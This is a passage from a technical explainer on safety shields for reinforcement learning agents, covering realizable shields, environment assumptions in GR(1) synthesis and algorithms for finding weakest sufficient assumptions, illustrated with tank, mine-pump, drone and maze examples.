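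The same method would work well for the 50-second tank. Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to respond, and the agent opens the valve only at level 1. The environment can add at most 100 litres during the holding time, and the tank has room for 98. Once the actual rise is 2 litres less than the maximum possible by that time, this opening can no longer cause a violation. The controller therefore has to call the operator only if the level has reached 80 or 81 after 40 seconds, which leaves ten seconds before the earliest possible violation. In the calm tank, the level would practically never be that high by then.

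Calling the operator is useful only if the operator can do something the controller cannot, such as opening a drain or closing the valve early. Li and colleagues use a very simple model of the operator and leave more complex models of human drivers to future work. Bloem and colleagues caution that human intervention may be an option only in specific settings. Training a learning agent through thousands of simulated episodes is unlikely to be such a setting.

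### Checking for a safe action before deployment

Some shields check a set of rules at each step and search for an action that satisfies all of them, instead of solving a game in advance. During operation, they can reach a step where no such action exists. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) calls a shield "proper" if it can supply a safe action for every observation and every state of its memory.

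Before deployment, Kim and colleagues check whether the agent has a safe action for every combination of observation and memory. They treat the observation and memory as the environment's choices and the action as the agent's. If some combination leaves the agent without a safe action, the designer has to change the rules. This check may never finish for rules about real-valued quantities that refer back to earlier steps, so they use only rules where the current state and action determine the next values that matter.

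They tested the approach on a simulated robot that had to reach a target without a map. One set of rules prevented collisions. Another stopped the robot from going in circles by forbidding it to repeat a recent action in the same position. The shield remembered a fixed number of recent moves and divided the possible actions into cells, treating two actions in the same cell as equal. The table shows in how many of 500 test episodes the shield found no permitted action:

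| Moves remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With 100 remembered moves and 30 action cells, the shield never failed in 500 test episodes, but the check showed that the rules were unrealizable, because 100 remembered moves are enough to forbid all 30 cells at one position. The test result is weak evidence, since it is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

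A shield with realizable rules can still fail if its sensors miss an obstacle. Kim and colleagues also tested an agent that had no access to its distance sensors, and it collided in 78 per cent of runs. The shield with both sets of rules reduced this to about 1 per cent. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that the shield's own sensors did not detect.

The check can also be too strict because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, it covers states that a shielded agent would never reach. By the same standard, the drone grid would fail because of cell 4A, even though a drone that starts in 1A with a game-based shield never enters that cell.

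*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends realizability to models estimated from data. Its model is an uncertain MDP, in which an adversary picks the worst probabilities that the data allow. A shield is realizable if an agent that has obeyed it so far can continue to do so, whatever the adversary picks. The paper proves that its shield is realizable if the computed bound on the worst-case risk at the start does not exceed the operator's limit.

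Here a shield may be impossible because the designer has too little data. If an action has never led to a bad state in 10 trials, a 95 per cent confidence interval still allows a risk of up to 31 per cent. After 1,000 such trials, the upper limit is 0.4 per cent. In one version of Pac-Man, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could not construct a shield from small samples, but they could from larger ones. They could construct a shield from single best estimates even with little data, but it often failed to meet the required level of safety.

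## How is an assumption about the environment written into the game, and can the agent exploit it?

Limiting the inflow to 1 litre a second makes a shield possible for the 50-second tank, but the original range of 1 to 2 litres was already an assumption. Every environment model leaves out some behaviour, and the shield's guarantee covers only the behaviour the model includes. A designer can build an assumption into the model or write it as a separate formula. Either way, the designer must decide who wins the game when the assumption fails. Giving the win to the agent can reward it for causing the failure, even though the rule seems fair.

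### The environment model as an assumption

In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, each state pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the environment model, which is also an automaton. At each step, both automata read the current observation and the agent's action. The specification automaton has a set of states Q and stays in the subset F until a violation occurs. The model automaton has a set of states Q_M and stays in the subset F_M as long as the observations fit the model. The safe pairs are

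(F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M)).

The sign × stands for all pairs with one member from each set, ∪ joins two sets, and Q_M \ F_M contains the states of Q_M that are not in F_M. The first half of the formula covers every pair in which the specification still holds, and the second half covers every pair in which the environment has departed from its model.

| Specification | Environment | Pair in the game |
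|---|---|---|
| holds | within its model | safe |
| broken | within its model | unsafe |
| holds | outside its model | safe (paradise) |
| broken | outside its model | safe (paradise) |

The last two rows make up the paradise state. Once an observation has contradicted the model, no later observation can undo the contradiction, so every later pair is safe and the agent has won. But if the tank overflows while both flows are still within their ranges, the play has visited an unsafe pair, and a later departure from the model does not help the agent.

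Without the second half of the formula, no shield could exist for the tank. The environment could win at any moment by reporting a level of 100 litres, even if the tank had been half full a second earlier.

Every action in the paradise state leads back to it, so at runtime the shield permits all of them. Suppose the level jumps from 60 to 65 litres while the valve is closed, perhaps because of a leaking valve or a faulty reading. The shield then stops protecting the tank, although 34 litres of room remain below the limit.

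A gap in the model can also send the game to the paradise state by mistake. Suppose a designer expects that the agent will never open the valve above level 95 and therefore lists no next level for that action. In the game, opening the valve at level 96 leads straight to the paradise state, so the shield permits it, even though the real tank continues to fill. Alshiekh and colleagues exclude such gaps by requiring that every run of the real environment stays within F_M. A designer can check part of this requirement automatically by testing whether the model lists at least one next observation for every state and action.

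### Assumptions as formulas

Designers often write assumptions separately from the model, which makes them easier to read and change. The usual form is the implication

Ass → Gua,

where Ass combines all the assumptions and Gua all the guarantees. An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part false. The agent therefore loses only those plays in which the environment satisfies every assumption and some guarantee fails.

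For arbitrary formulas in temporal logic, the time needed to synthesize a system can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Many tools therefore use a fragment called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use it to build shields. A GR(1) specification has the form

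(θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF J₁ᵉ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘᵉ) → (θˢ ∧ G ρˢ ∧ GF J₁ˢ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₙˢ).

The superscript *e* marks the environment's parts and *s* the system's, where the system is the agent together with its shield. G means "always", and GF, as before, means "infinitely often". Each side has an initial condition θ, a transition rule ρ that must hold at every step, and a list of conditions J that must recur forever. For the water tank, the parts could be:

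| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Initial (θ) | The tank starts half full | The valve starts closed |
| Transition (G ρ) | With the valve open, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres a second | The level stays between 1 and 99 litres |
| Recurrence (GF J) | Someone draws water again and again | The valve opens again and again |

The initial and transition parts are safety properties, and the recurrence parts are liveness properties. The environment's transition rule may refer to the current state and the environment's next move, but not to the system's next move, because the environment moves first.

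*Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) shows how to solve the resulting game in a number of symbolic steps proportional to *mnN*², where *m* and *n* are the numbers of recurring assumptions and guarantees and *N* is the number of states. A symbolic step processes a whole set of states at once. Doubling the number of guarantees doubles this bound, while adding an on/off variable can double the number of states and so quadruple the bound.

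A transition rule in GR(1) relates only two neighbouring steps, but the designer can add variables that store earlier events, such as how long the valve has been open. The 2011 paper uses such variables to specify an industrial bus arbiter, which is a circuit that decides which device may use a shared connection. However, GR(1) cannot express several separate conditions of the form "if *p* recurs, then *q* recurs", each with its own *p* and *q*.

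### The mine pump

Georgescu and colleagues illustrate GR(1) with a standard example, a pump that removes water from a mine. The environment controls two signals, *highwater* and *methane*, and the agent controls *pump*. The specification has two guarantees and two assumptions, where X means "at the next step" and Y "at the previous step":

- **Guarantee 1:** G(highwater → X pump). After a high-water reading, the pump must run.
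- **Guarantee 2:** G(methane → X ¬pump). After a methane reading, the pump must be off, because it could ignite the gas.
- **Assumption 1:** G((Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬highwater). After two steps of pumping, the water is not high.
- **Assumption 2:** G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane). High water and methane never occur together.

The two guarantees determine which pump settings a shield can permit:

| Current reading | Permitted setting at the next step |
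|---|---|
| neither | on or off |
| high water only | on |
| methane only | off |
| both | none |

Assumption 2 excludes the last row, so the agent always has a permitted setting. In the first row, it can choose between settings. Georgescu and colleagues point out that this choice is useful if, for example, the price of electricity varies.

Without assumption 2, the specification is unrealizable. The environment wins by signalling high water and methane together at the first step. At the second step, guarantee 1 requires the pump to be on and guarantee 2 requires it to be off, so one of them must fail. Assumption 1 does not prevent this, because the pump has not yet run for two steps.

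Assumption 1 is unnecessary for realizability. Under assumption 2, the rules in the table always leave a permitted setting, even if pumping never lowers the water. A designer could delete assumption 1 so that the guarantee depends on fewer assumptions, and the shield would permit the same settings.

Under assumption 2, a simultaneous reading counts as a violation, like a departure from the tank model. Georgescu and colleagues say the shield's behaviour is undefined after such a reading, and their own system responds by rewriting the specification.

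### Why a liveness assumption does not prevent an overflow

Replacing assumption 2 with a weaker liveness assumption, such as "again and again, there is neither high water nor methane", does not help. The environment can signal both dangers at the first step, which makes a guarantee fail at the second, and then signal neither danger from then on. The assumption holds over the whole run, but the guarantee has already failed.

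The same argument applies to any safety guarantee that the agent cannot enforce, as long as the environment can still satisfy the liveness assumption after the violation. The environment has a counterstrategy that forces a violation after finitely many steps. By definition, every finite sequence of events has some continuation that satisfies a liveness property, so the environment can force the violation first and satisfy the assumption later.

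Assuming that someone draws water again and again does not help with the 50-second tank, because the environment can overflow the tank before the first draw. Suppose instead that the assumption includes a deadline, and someone draws at least 1 litre in every 25-second period. At least 2 litres then leave the tank during a 50-second holding time, so the level rises by at most 98 litres. The agent can safely open the valve at level 1 and close it once the level has reached 51. The deadline makes the assumption a safety assumption, since 25 seconds without a draw are enough to disprove it.

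The argument fails if the violation itself prevents the environment from satisfying the assumption. Suppose the designer's model includes a cut-off that permanently closes all the taps after an overflow. The designer meant the liveness assumption to describe ordinary water use, but every overflow now makes it false, because nobody can draw water again. The implication is then true, so the risk of overflow doesn't limit the water levels at which the agent may open the valve.

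Liveness assumptions become useful when the guarantees themselves include liveness. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give an example from their work on hardware. The environment controls the signals *req* (request) and *cancel*, and the system controls *grant*. The specification has two requirements:

- G(req → X F grant): after each request, a grant must eventually follow, where F means "eventually".
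- G((cancel ∨ grant) → X ¬grant): after a cancellation or a grant, the next step must have no grant.

The environment can defeat every system by sending *cancel* forever after a request. The failure can't be detected at any single step, because a grant could always come later. If the designer assumes that *cancel* is off infinitely often, the system can succeed by keeping *grant* off while a request is waiting and granting the request at the step after *cancel* is off. The stronger safety assumption that *cancel* never occurs would also work, but then the synthesized system could ignore *cancel*.

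A shield can use liveness assumptions in a similar way. Like other shields, the shield of Georgescu and colleagues blocks actions that would break a safety rule. It also blocks actions after which the environment could prevent the agent from ever reaching its recurring goals. This keeps the goals achievable but does not force the agent to pursue them, so an agent that always waits could obey the shield and never reach a goal.

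### Satisfying the implication the wrong way

The implication Ass → Gua is true whenever Ass is false, so a system can satisfy it without meeting any guarantee. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Chatterjee and colleagues show several ways it can happen with the specification "*out* stays on until *in* comes on, and *in* does come on". The environment controls *in*, so the system cannot guarantee this alone. Each of the following assumptions makes the implication realizable:

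| Assumption | How the system satisfies the implication |
|---|---|
| *in* eventually comes on | It keeps *out* on and waits |
| false | It can do anything |
| *out* eventually comes on | It keeps *out* off forever |
| *out* is eventually off | It keeps *out* on forever |

Only the first assumption is useful. No environment can satisfy the second, and the system can make the last two false because they depend on a signal it controls. Chatterjee and colleagues exclude all but the first by requiring that the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does.

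The problem is harder to notice when each assumption looks reasonable. Suppose the designer of the mine pump knows that water keeps seeping into the mine, and so adds a third assumption that high water returns infinitely often. An agent can now satisfy the implication by running the pump continuously. Under assumption 1, high water can't occur after two steps of pumping, which contradicts the new assumption. At least one of the two must fail, so the implication is true even if the agent keeps pumping when methane is present.

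In their 2014 paper, Bloem and colleagues give a similar example with requests and grants:

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g).

The environment controls the request *r* and the system controls the grant *g*. The operator W means that a condition holds until an event occurs, or forever if the event never occurs. The environment is supposed to make infinitely many requests but not to repeat a request before receiving a grant. In return, the system is supposed to grant every request at the next step.

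The system can satisfy this formula by never granting anything. After the first request, the environment must wait for a grant before making another. If it waits forever, it breaks the assumption that it makes infinitely many requests, and if it makes another request, it breaks the assumption that it waits. Either way, the formula holds even though the system ignored the only legitimate request. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players is injured, and then injures one of them.

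In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) call a specification non-well-separated if the system can escape its guarantees by forcing the environment to break its assumptions. Their method detects this problem and computes a strategy that shows the designer how the system could do it.

Synthesis tools do produce such strategies. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) demonstrate this in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* with a maze of three columns and two rows, where walls allow movement between the rows only in the middle column. A robot starts in the lower right corner and must visit both that corner and the upper left corner infinitely often. An obstacle, which is a second robot, starts in the lower left corner. At each step, the obstacle moves first and the robot sees where it went.

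If the obstacle could stand in the middle column forever, the robot could not cross. The specification therefore assumes that the obstacle visits the lower left and upper right corners infinitely often. A sensible robot would wait for the obstacle to pass and then cross. The synthesis tool slugs instead produced a strategy in which the robot waits for the obstacle to move to the upper row, drives into the lower left corner and stays there. The obstacle can no longer return to that corner, which violates the assumption, so the strategy is formally correct even though the robot never reaches the upper left corner.

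### Four goals for handling assumptions

Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a system whose guarantees depend on assumptions:

- **Be correct:** meet the guarantees whenever the environment satisfies the assumptions.
- **Don't be lazy:** continue to meet the guarantees as well as possible when an assumption fails.
- **Never give up:** if the guarantees are impossible to enforce, still try to meet them in case the environment is less hostile than it could be.
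- **Cooperate:** where possible, allow or help the environment to satisfy the assumptions.

The plain implication requires only the first goal. The never-granting system is correct but does not cooperate. To illustrate laziness, Bloem and colleagues describe an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. If 100 or more planes arrive, the assumption fails, and a system that satisfies the implication may stop serving planes altogether. It would be better to serve them more slowly or turn one away. A shield in the paradise state has the same fault, since it permits every action even if the agent could still keep the tank safe.

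The second and third goals differ in whether the system can still force success. An agent at a safe water level after one faulty reading usually can, so it should keep trying to succeed. A drone in cell 4A cannot, but it should still fly north in case the air is calm, as the admissible strategies in the previous section do.

Bloem and colleagues express the differences as payoffs, where only the order within each column matters:

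| Assumptions | Guarantees | Plain implication | Avoiding laziness | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold | hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| fail | hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| fail | fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| hold | fail | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Under the plain implication, a system that cannot meet its guarantees can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by making the assumptions fail too. The cooperative payoffs reverse this incentive, because they rank failure of both the assumptions and the guarantees below failure of only one. These payoffs suit a design in which the "environment" is another component of the same machine, where forcing that component to violate the assumptions would make the whole machine malfunction.

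Bloem and colleagues compare eleven approaches, none of which meets all four goals. Assume-guarantee synthesis, which designs several processes together, meets the first and the last.

### Strict semantics

One way to limit the exploitation of assumptions is to use strict GR(1) semantics, which require the system to keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. The system can then no longer break a guarantee now and justify it with an assumption that will fail later.

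In the game described in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, the environment must first choose an input at each step that fits its transition rule, and then the system must choose an output that fits its own. The first side without a legal move loses. If both sides can always move, the recurrence conditions decide who wins.

Strict semantics rule out the never-granting system in the first request example. When the environment makes a request at step 0, the system must grant it at step 1. Otherwise, the system breaks a safety guarantee before the environment has broken any safety assumption, and it loses. The same rule prevents the mine agent from pumping in methane and makes an overflow count as a loss in the tank whose taps close after a flood.

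Bloem and colleagues show that a small change to the request example defeats this solution. They replace the guarantee "grant every request at the next step" with "grant every request eventually":

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → F g).

The system can again win by never granting anything. It has not broken its guarantee at any step, because a grant could still come later. The environment must either wait forever or repeat its request too early, and either choice violates an assumption.

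A safety guarantee with a long deadline has the same weakness. Suppose the environment must make a new request within three steps of the last one and must not make it before receiving a grant, while the system must grant each request within five steps. If the system grants nothing, the environment has to break one of its two rules by step 3, before the system misses its own deadline at step 5. Strict semantics therefore prevent only those tricks in which the system has to break a safety guarantee before the assumption fails.

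The safety game of Alshiekh and colleagues follows the same principle. An overflow counts against the agent only if it happens before the environment leaves its model. Like strict semantics, the game offers no protection if the agent can force the environment out of its model first, as it can by opening the valve at level 96, for which the model has no entry.

### Keeping the assumptions achievable

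Another approach limits when the system may prevent the environment from satisfying the assumptions. Bloem and colleagues describe two versions from work by D'Ippolito, Braberman and others. An assumption-preserving system never makes the assumptions impossible to satisfy. A best-effort system may do so, but only where no other system that meets the guarantees could have kept them satisfiable. Every assumption-preserving system is also a best-effort system.

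Designers can ensure that every synthesized system is assumption-preserving by first checking that the environment can satisfy its assumptions whatever the system does. They do this by exchanging the roles of the two players in the specification. Chatterjee and colleagues' condition on assumptions is essentially the same test. Bloem and colleagues call it rather strong. In the maze, for example, the obstacle cannot guarantee visits to both of its corners, because a hostile robot could stay in the middle column. The specification therefore fails the test, even though a robot that waits its turn would meet its own goals and let the obstacle visit both corners.

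Majumdar and colleagues place the requirement on the robot's strategy instead. They call a strategy non-conflicting if, after any finite sequence of moves, the environment can still continue in a way that satisfies its liveness assumptions. The environment may violate these assumptions anyway, but the robot's strategy does not force it to.

The designer cannot add this requirement as another guarantee in the formula, because it is not a property of individual runs. If the obstacle never reaches the upper right corner, it may have had a free path and not used it, or the robot may have been ready to block every attempt. The recorded moves could be identical in both cases, so an algorithm has to consider what else the obstacle could have done to tell them apart.

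The standard GR(1) algorithm finds winning states with three nested loops. With one recurring assumption and one recurring guarantee, it accepts a state for any of three reasons:

- The state satisfies the guarantee, and the system can continue from there to another accepted state.
- The system can force a move closer to such a state.
- The state does not satisfy the assumption, and the system can force the play to stay among accepted states.

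The third reason lets the system wait while the environment has not yet met the assumption. But it applies equally to a robot that waits for the obstacle to move and to one that stands in the obstacle's path.

Majumdar and colleagues add a fourth loop and a stricter condition for waiting. Let W be the states the new loop has already accepted, X the candidate states and F_A the states that satisfy the assumption. The system may wait in a state only if some move leads from it into W and the system can force the next state into W or into the part of X outside F_A. Every waiting state must therefore have a move that leads closer to the goal, even if only the environment can make it. If the system can make that move, its strategy does so.

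The proof also requires every play that meets the guarantees to meet the assumptions. If an assumption fails this check, Majumdar and colleagues add it to the system's guarantees. This does not change which plays count as correct, because the guarantees matter only when all the assumptions hold.

The worst-case number of symbolic steps grows at the same rate as for the standard algorithm, but in the experiments the new strategies were much larger. The table shows the number of states in each strategy and the computing time:

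| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 states, under 1 s | 2,144 states, 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

In all five mazes, the standard algorithm produced a strategy in which the robot blocked the obstacle. This partly explains why its strategies were small, since parking in the right place takes few instructions. To test this, Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, so the robot could no longer block it. In the 3 × 20 maze, the standard strategy grew from 64 to 3,926 states, compared with 6,000 for the new algorithm.

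They also ran both algorithms on three specifications that contained only safety requirements. For the realizable ones, the algorithms returned the same strategy in almost the same time. A shield that enforces only safety therefore gains nothing from the new method, and its designer still has to look for gaps in the environment model. The method is relevant to shields that also keep recurring goals achievable.

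*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) presents "kind" controllers, which never prevent the environment from satisfying any of its assumptions, even where the specification would allow it. The paper also provides faster checks for detecting specifications that let a controller do this.

A non-conflicting strategy may not exist, and Majumdar and colleagues leave open how to find the strategy that interferes least when none does. Even a non-conflicting strategy guarantees only that the environment has at least one way to satisfy its assumptions in the model, and the real environment may be unable to use it. In the maze, the robot follows the obstacle into the middle column and waits there until the obstacle has reached the upper right corner. If the obstacle first has to return to the lower left to recharge its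 battery, the robot blocks it. The model did not include the battery, so the algorithm counted the direct route to the upper right as sufficient.

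## How is the weakest assumption that works found?

The 50-second tank becomes winnable under several assumptions. For example, the designer can assume that the pipe delivers at most 1 litre a second, or that someone draws at least 1 litre in every 25-second period. The shield protects the tank only while its assumption holds, so the designer wants an assumption that rules out as little as possible. One assumption is weaker than another if it allows every run the other allows, and more.

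If the designer has already chosen the form of the assumption, finding the weakest one that works may take only arithmetic. For example, assumptions of the form "the pipe delivers at most *x* litres in any 50 seconds" become weaker as *x* grows. With *x* = 98, the agent can open the valve at level 1, and the level is at most 99 when the holding time ends. With *x* = 99, the level can reach 100, and no shield exists. The weakest assumption of this form that works therefore allows 98 litres, almost twice the 50 litres allowed by a limit of 1 litre a second.

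Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann wanted an algorithm that finds an assumption from the specification alone. They call an assumption ψ sufficient for a specification φ if the implication ψ → φ is realizable. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* remarks that every specification is a sufficient assumption for itself. Such an assumption doesn't help a designer, because it takes for granted the requirement that the system is supposed to meet. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add two conditions. As before, the environment must be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the system does, and the assumption should also be as weak as possible.

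### Weakening "never cancel"

In the request example from the previous section, the system must eventually grant each request, but not at the step after a cancellation or another grant, so the environment can win by cancelling forever. At each step, the system first sets *grant* and then reads *req* and *cancel*. In the table below, each assumption is weaker than the one above it:

| Assumption | Meaning | Sufficient? |
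|---|---|---|
| G(¬cancel) | The environment never cancels | yes |
| GF(¬cancel) | *cancel* is off again and again | yes |
| G(req → X F ¬cancel) | After each request, *cancel* is off at some later step | yes |
| G(req → F ¬cancel) | *cancel* is off at the step of each request or at some later step | no |

The second assumption requires the environment to keep switching *cancel* off even if nobody has requested anything. The third removes this unnecessary requirement. The fourth differs from the third only in also counting the step of the request itself, but this lets the environment win.

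Suppose the environment sends a request without a cancellation at step 0. Its next moves depend on whether the system grants the request at step 1:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If the system grants at step 1** | | | |
| Environment sends | request | request | cancel |
| *grant* | off | on | must stay off |
| **If the system waits** | | | |
| Environment sends | request | cancel | cancel |
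| *grant* | off | off | must stay off |

If the system grants at step 1, it can't grant again at step 2, and the cancellations prevent any later grant, so the request from step 1 is never answered. If the system waits, the cancellations start one step earlier and the request from step 0 is never answered. In both cases *cancel* was off whenever a request arrived, so the environment has satisfied the fourth assumption.

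The third assumption guarantees that *cancel* is off at some step after the request, so the system can wait for that step and grant at the next one, as before.

Chatterjee and colleagues weaken the third assumption further, to G(req → X F(¬cancel ∨ grant)), which lets the environment cancel forever once the system has granted the last request. They weaken it again by releasing the environment from all obligations as soon as the system makes a forbidden grant. According to the paper, infinitely many sufficient assumptions lie between the third and fourth rows of the table.

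### Why there may be no single weakest assumption

Some specifications have several sufficient assumptions and no weakest one. Chatterjee and colleagues show this with

(out U in₁) ∨ (¬out U in₂).

The operator U means that an event eventually occurs and that a condition holds until it does. The system can meet the requirement by keeping *out* either on until *in₁* arrives or off until *in₂* arrives. The environment controls both inputs and may never send either.

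The assumption "*in₁* eventually arrives" is sufficient, because the system can keep *out* on and wait. The assumption "*in₂* eventually arrives" is also sufficient, because the system can keep *out* off. There is no single weakest assumption, because it would have to allow every run in which at least one of the inputs arrives, and the system cannot handle all of those runs. If the system starts with *out* on, the environment can withhold *in₁* forever and send *in₂* at the second step, when it is too late to help. If the system starts with *out* off, the environment can do the reverse. The specification does not determine which input to rely on, so the designer has to decide.

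A weaker assumption can also leave the system with less freedom. In another example from the paper, the system must turn *out* on at the step after each *in*, but never at two steps in a row. The environment wins by sending *in* twice in a row, so the natural assumption is that it never does. Chatterjee and colleagues construct a weaker assumption that is still sufficient. It differs from the natural one only by letting the environment repeat *in* any number of times in runs where the system turns *out* on without a preceding *in*. The system now has to avoid doing this, although the specification permits it.

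### Forbidding only the fatal moves

Because of these difficulties, Chatterjee and colleagues work with the moves of the game instead of comparing sets of runs. Their algorithm for safety assumptions has two parts:

1. Start with all the safe states. Remove every state from which no move leads to a remaining state, and repeat until nothing changes. The states that remain form the cooperative region, from which the two players could stay safe forever if they worked together.
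2. Forbid exactly those environment moves that lead out of the cooperative region.

The first part resembles the backward algorithm for the winning region, but it keeps an action if at least one of the environment's possible responses leads to a good outcome, rather than requiring all of them to.

A small game from *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* shows what the algorithm produces. The agent chooses *o₁* or *o₂*, and the environment replies with *i₁* or *i₂*. The play is safe forever if the subscripts match and unsafe otherwise.

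| Agent's choice | Reply *i₁* | Reply *i₂* |
|---|---|---|
| *o₁* | safe | unsafe |
| *o₂* | unsafe | safe |

The agent can't force a win, because the environment can always reply with the other number. But both choices also have a safe reply, so the positions after *o₁* and *o₂* are in the cooperative region. The algorithm forbids the two replies that leave this region, *i₂* after *o₁* and *i₁* after *o₂*.

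One of these prohibitions is enough to make the game winnable. If the environment may not reply to *o₁* with *i₂*, the agent can play *o₁* and win. But a shield built on this assumption alone would have to block *o₂*. With both prohibitions, the shield can permit either choice.

Chatterjee and colleagues call an assumption non-restrictive if it forbids no move that could be part of a safe run. They prove that the algorithm finds the unique smallest non-restrictive set of forbidden moves that is sufficient from every state in the cooperative region.

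Forbidding the set of fatal moves is sufficient because the agent always has a move that stays in the region, and the environment no longer has a permitted move that leaves it. If a designer left one of the fatal moves out of the set, the environment could make it at once in a play that starts just before that move, so the assumption would not be sufficient. If the designer forbade an additional move within the region, the assumption would exclude a safe run that uses this move.

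The paper also claims that the smallest set is unique for any single starting state. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* disproves this with the small game, where either prohibition is sufficient from the start and neither excludes a safe run. A shield designer can still rely on the version of the claim that covers all states, which is more useful because a shield should permit every action that is safe under the assumption. A set that protects only one path from the start would make the shield block the others.

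### Liveness assumptions

Shields that also keep recurring goals achievable may need liveness assumptions. Chatterjee and colleagues write these by marking some of the environment's moves as fair. If the play visits a state infinitely often, the environment must make each marked move from that state infinitely often. In the request example, the designer could mark the moves that leave *cancel* off.

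Finding the smallest sufficient set of marks is NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to do it quickly for all large games. Finding a set from which no mark can be removed is easier. The algorithm first marks every environment move, then removes one mark at a time as long as the agent can still win. It stops when every remaining mark is necessary. The result depends on the order of removal, so it may contain more marks than the smallest set. If the agent's goal is to visit certain states infinitely often, the procedure takes polynomial time.

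To check whether a set of marks is sufficient, the algorithm gives each marked move a fixed positive probability of occurring at random each time the game visits the state where it is available. The agent can win against every fair environment exactly when it can win this random game with probability 1. This is because a marked move whose state is visited infinitely often will, with probability 1, occur infinitely often.

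The complete method computes the forbidden moves and then the fair moves. For the request example, it produced an assumption that Chatterjee and colleagues could draw as an automaton but could not write as a temporal formula. The assumption allows every run in which *cancel* is off infinitely often, but it is stricter than the weakest formula they had found by hand. They still synthesized a working system from it.

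### Why a weak assumption may be implausible

In the published fragment of the drone grid, the only environment move that leads out of the cooperative region is the gust that diverts a drone flying north from 4A. The algorithm for safety assumptions therefore produces the strange assumption that this gust never happens, while the wind may divert the drone everywhere else. Under this assumption, the shield can permit seven of the eight actions in the fragment instead of five. It still blocks flying east from 4A, which ends in a building whatever the wind does.

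The wind does not depend on where the buildings are, so a gust is as likely in 4A as in any other cell. If the wind diverts one in ten drone flights overall, it will also divert about one in ten flights north from 4A.

The result for the 50-second tank is even less useful. The environment can always keep the water level constant, so every level from 1 to 99 litres belongs to the cooperative region. The algorithm forbids only four changes of level:

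| Valve | Forbidden changes of level |
|---|---|
| open | 98 to 100, 99 to 100, 99 to 101 |
| closed | 1 to 0 |

This amounts to assuming that the tank never overflows or runs dry, which is what the shield was supposed to ensure. The environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the agent does, so the assumption passes Chatterjee and colleagues' test. But the shield would let the agent open the valve at level 99 for 50 seconds, and would block only switches that break the holding rule. If the tank overflowed, the assumption would be broken and the agent would win the game.

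The limit of 98 litres in 50 seconds has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It excludes some harmless runs, such as those where the pipe delivers 99 litres while someone draws 50. However, a plumber can check it with a flow meter, and the shield still helps prevent an overflow.

Now suppose the environment is a second drone that shares a corridor of ten cells with the agent. The drones take turns, and the agent moves first. Each drone may stay or move to a neighbouring cell, and they collide if they are ever in the same cell. The agent can't win from any position, because the second drone can chase it to the end of the corridor and fly into it there.

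If the second drone hovered, the agent could always avoid a collision, so the cooperative region contains every position with the drones in different cells. Counting each move in each position separately, the second drone has 252 possible moves, and the algorithm forbids the 18 that take it into the agent's cell. In effect, the designer has assumed that the second drone will never cause a collision. The second drone may still fly towards the agent and stop one cell short, and the shield will let the agent hover directly in front of it.

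The same happens in every safety game. In *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023), Anand, Mallik and colleagues use the same set of forbidden moves and prove that the resulting assumption allows every safe run. A safe run never leaves the cooperative region, so it never contains a forbidden move. The assumption excludes only runs in which the environment makes safety impossible.

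For a given agent, a weaker assumption is a safer bet than a stronger one, since it holds in every run where the stronger one holds. This may not be true when the shield changes too, because a shield built on a different assumption permits different actions, which can change how often the environment has an opportunity to break the assumption. The original shield kept a drone that started in 1A out of 4A, so the gust in 4A could not harm it. A shield that assumes there is no such gust allows the drone to fly into 4A, where the gust could harm it if the assumption is false.

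The algorithm can't judge plausibility because its only input is the game, which lists what the environment can do, not what it is likely to do. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) describes environment assumptions as characterizing the environment's expected behaviour. To know what to expect, the designer needs evidence from outside the game. In the corridor, for example, a flight plan or geofencing software might keep the second drone in cells 1 to 5. Assuming the drone stays there also excludes harmless moves, such as flying into cell 6 while the agent is in cell 10, but the designer can check this assumption before the flight. If it holds, the agent is always safe in cells 6 to 10.

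### Assumptions that do not depend on the agent

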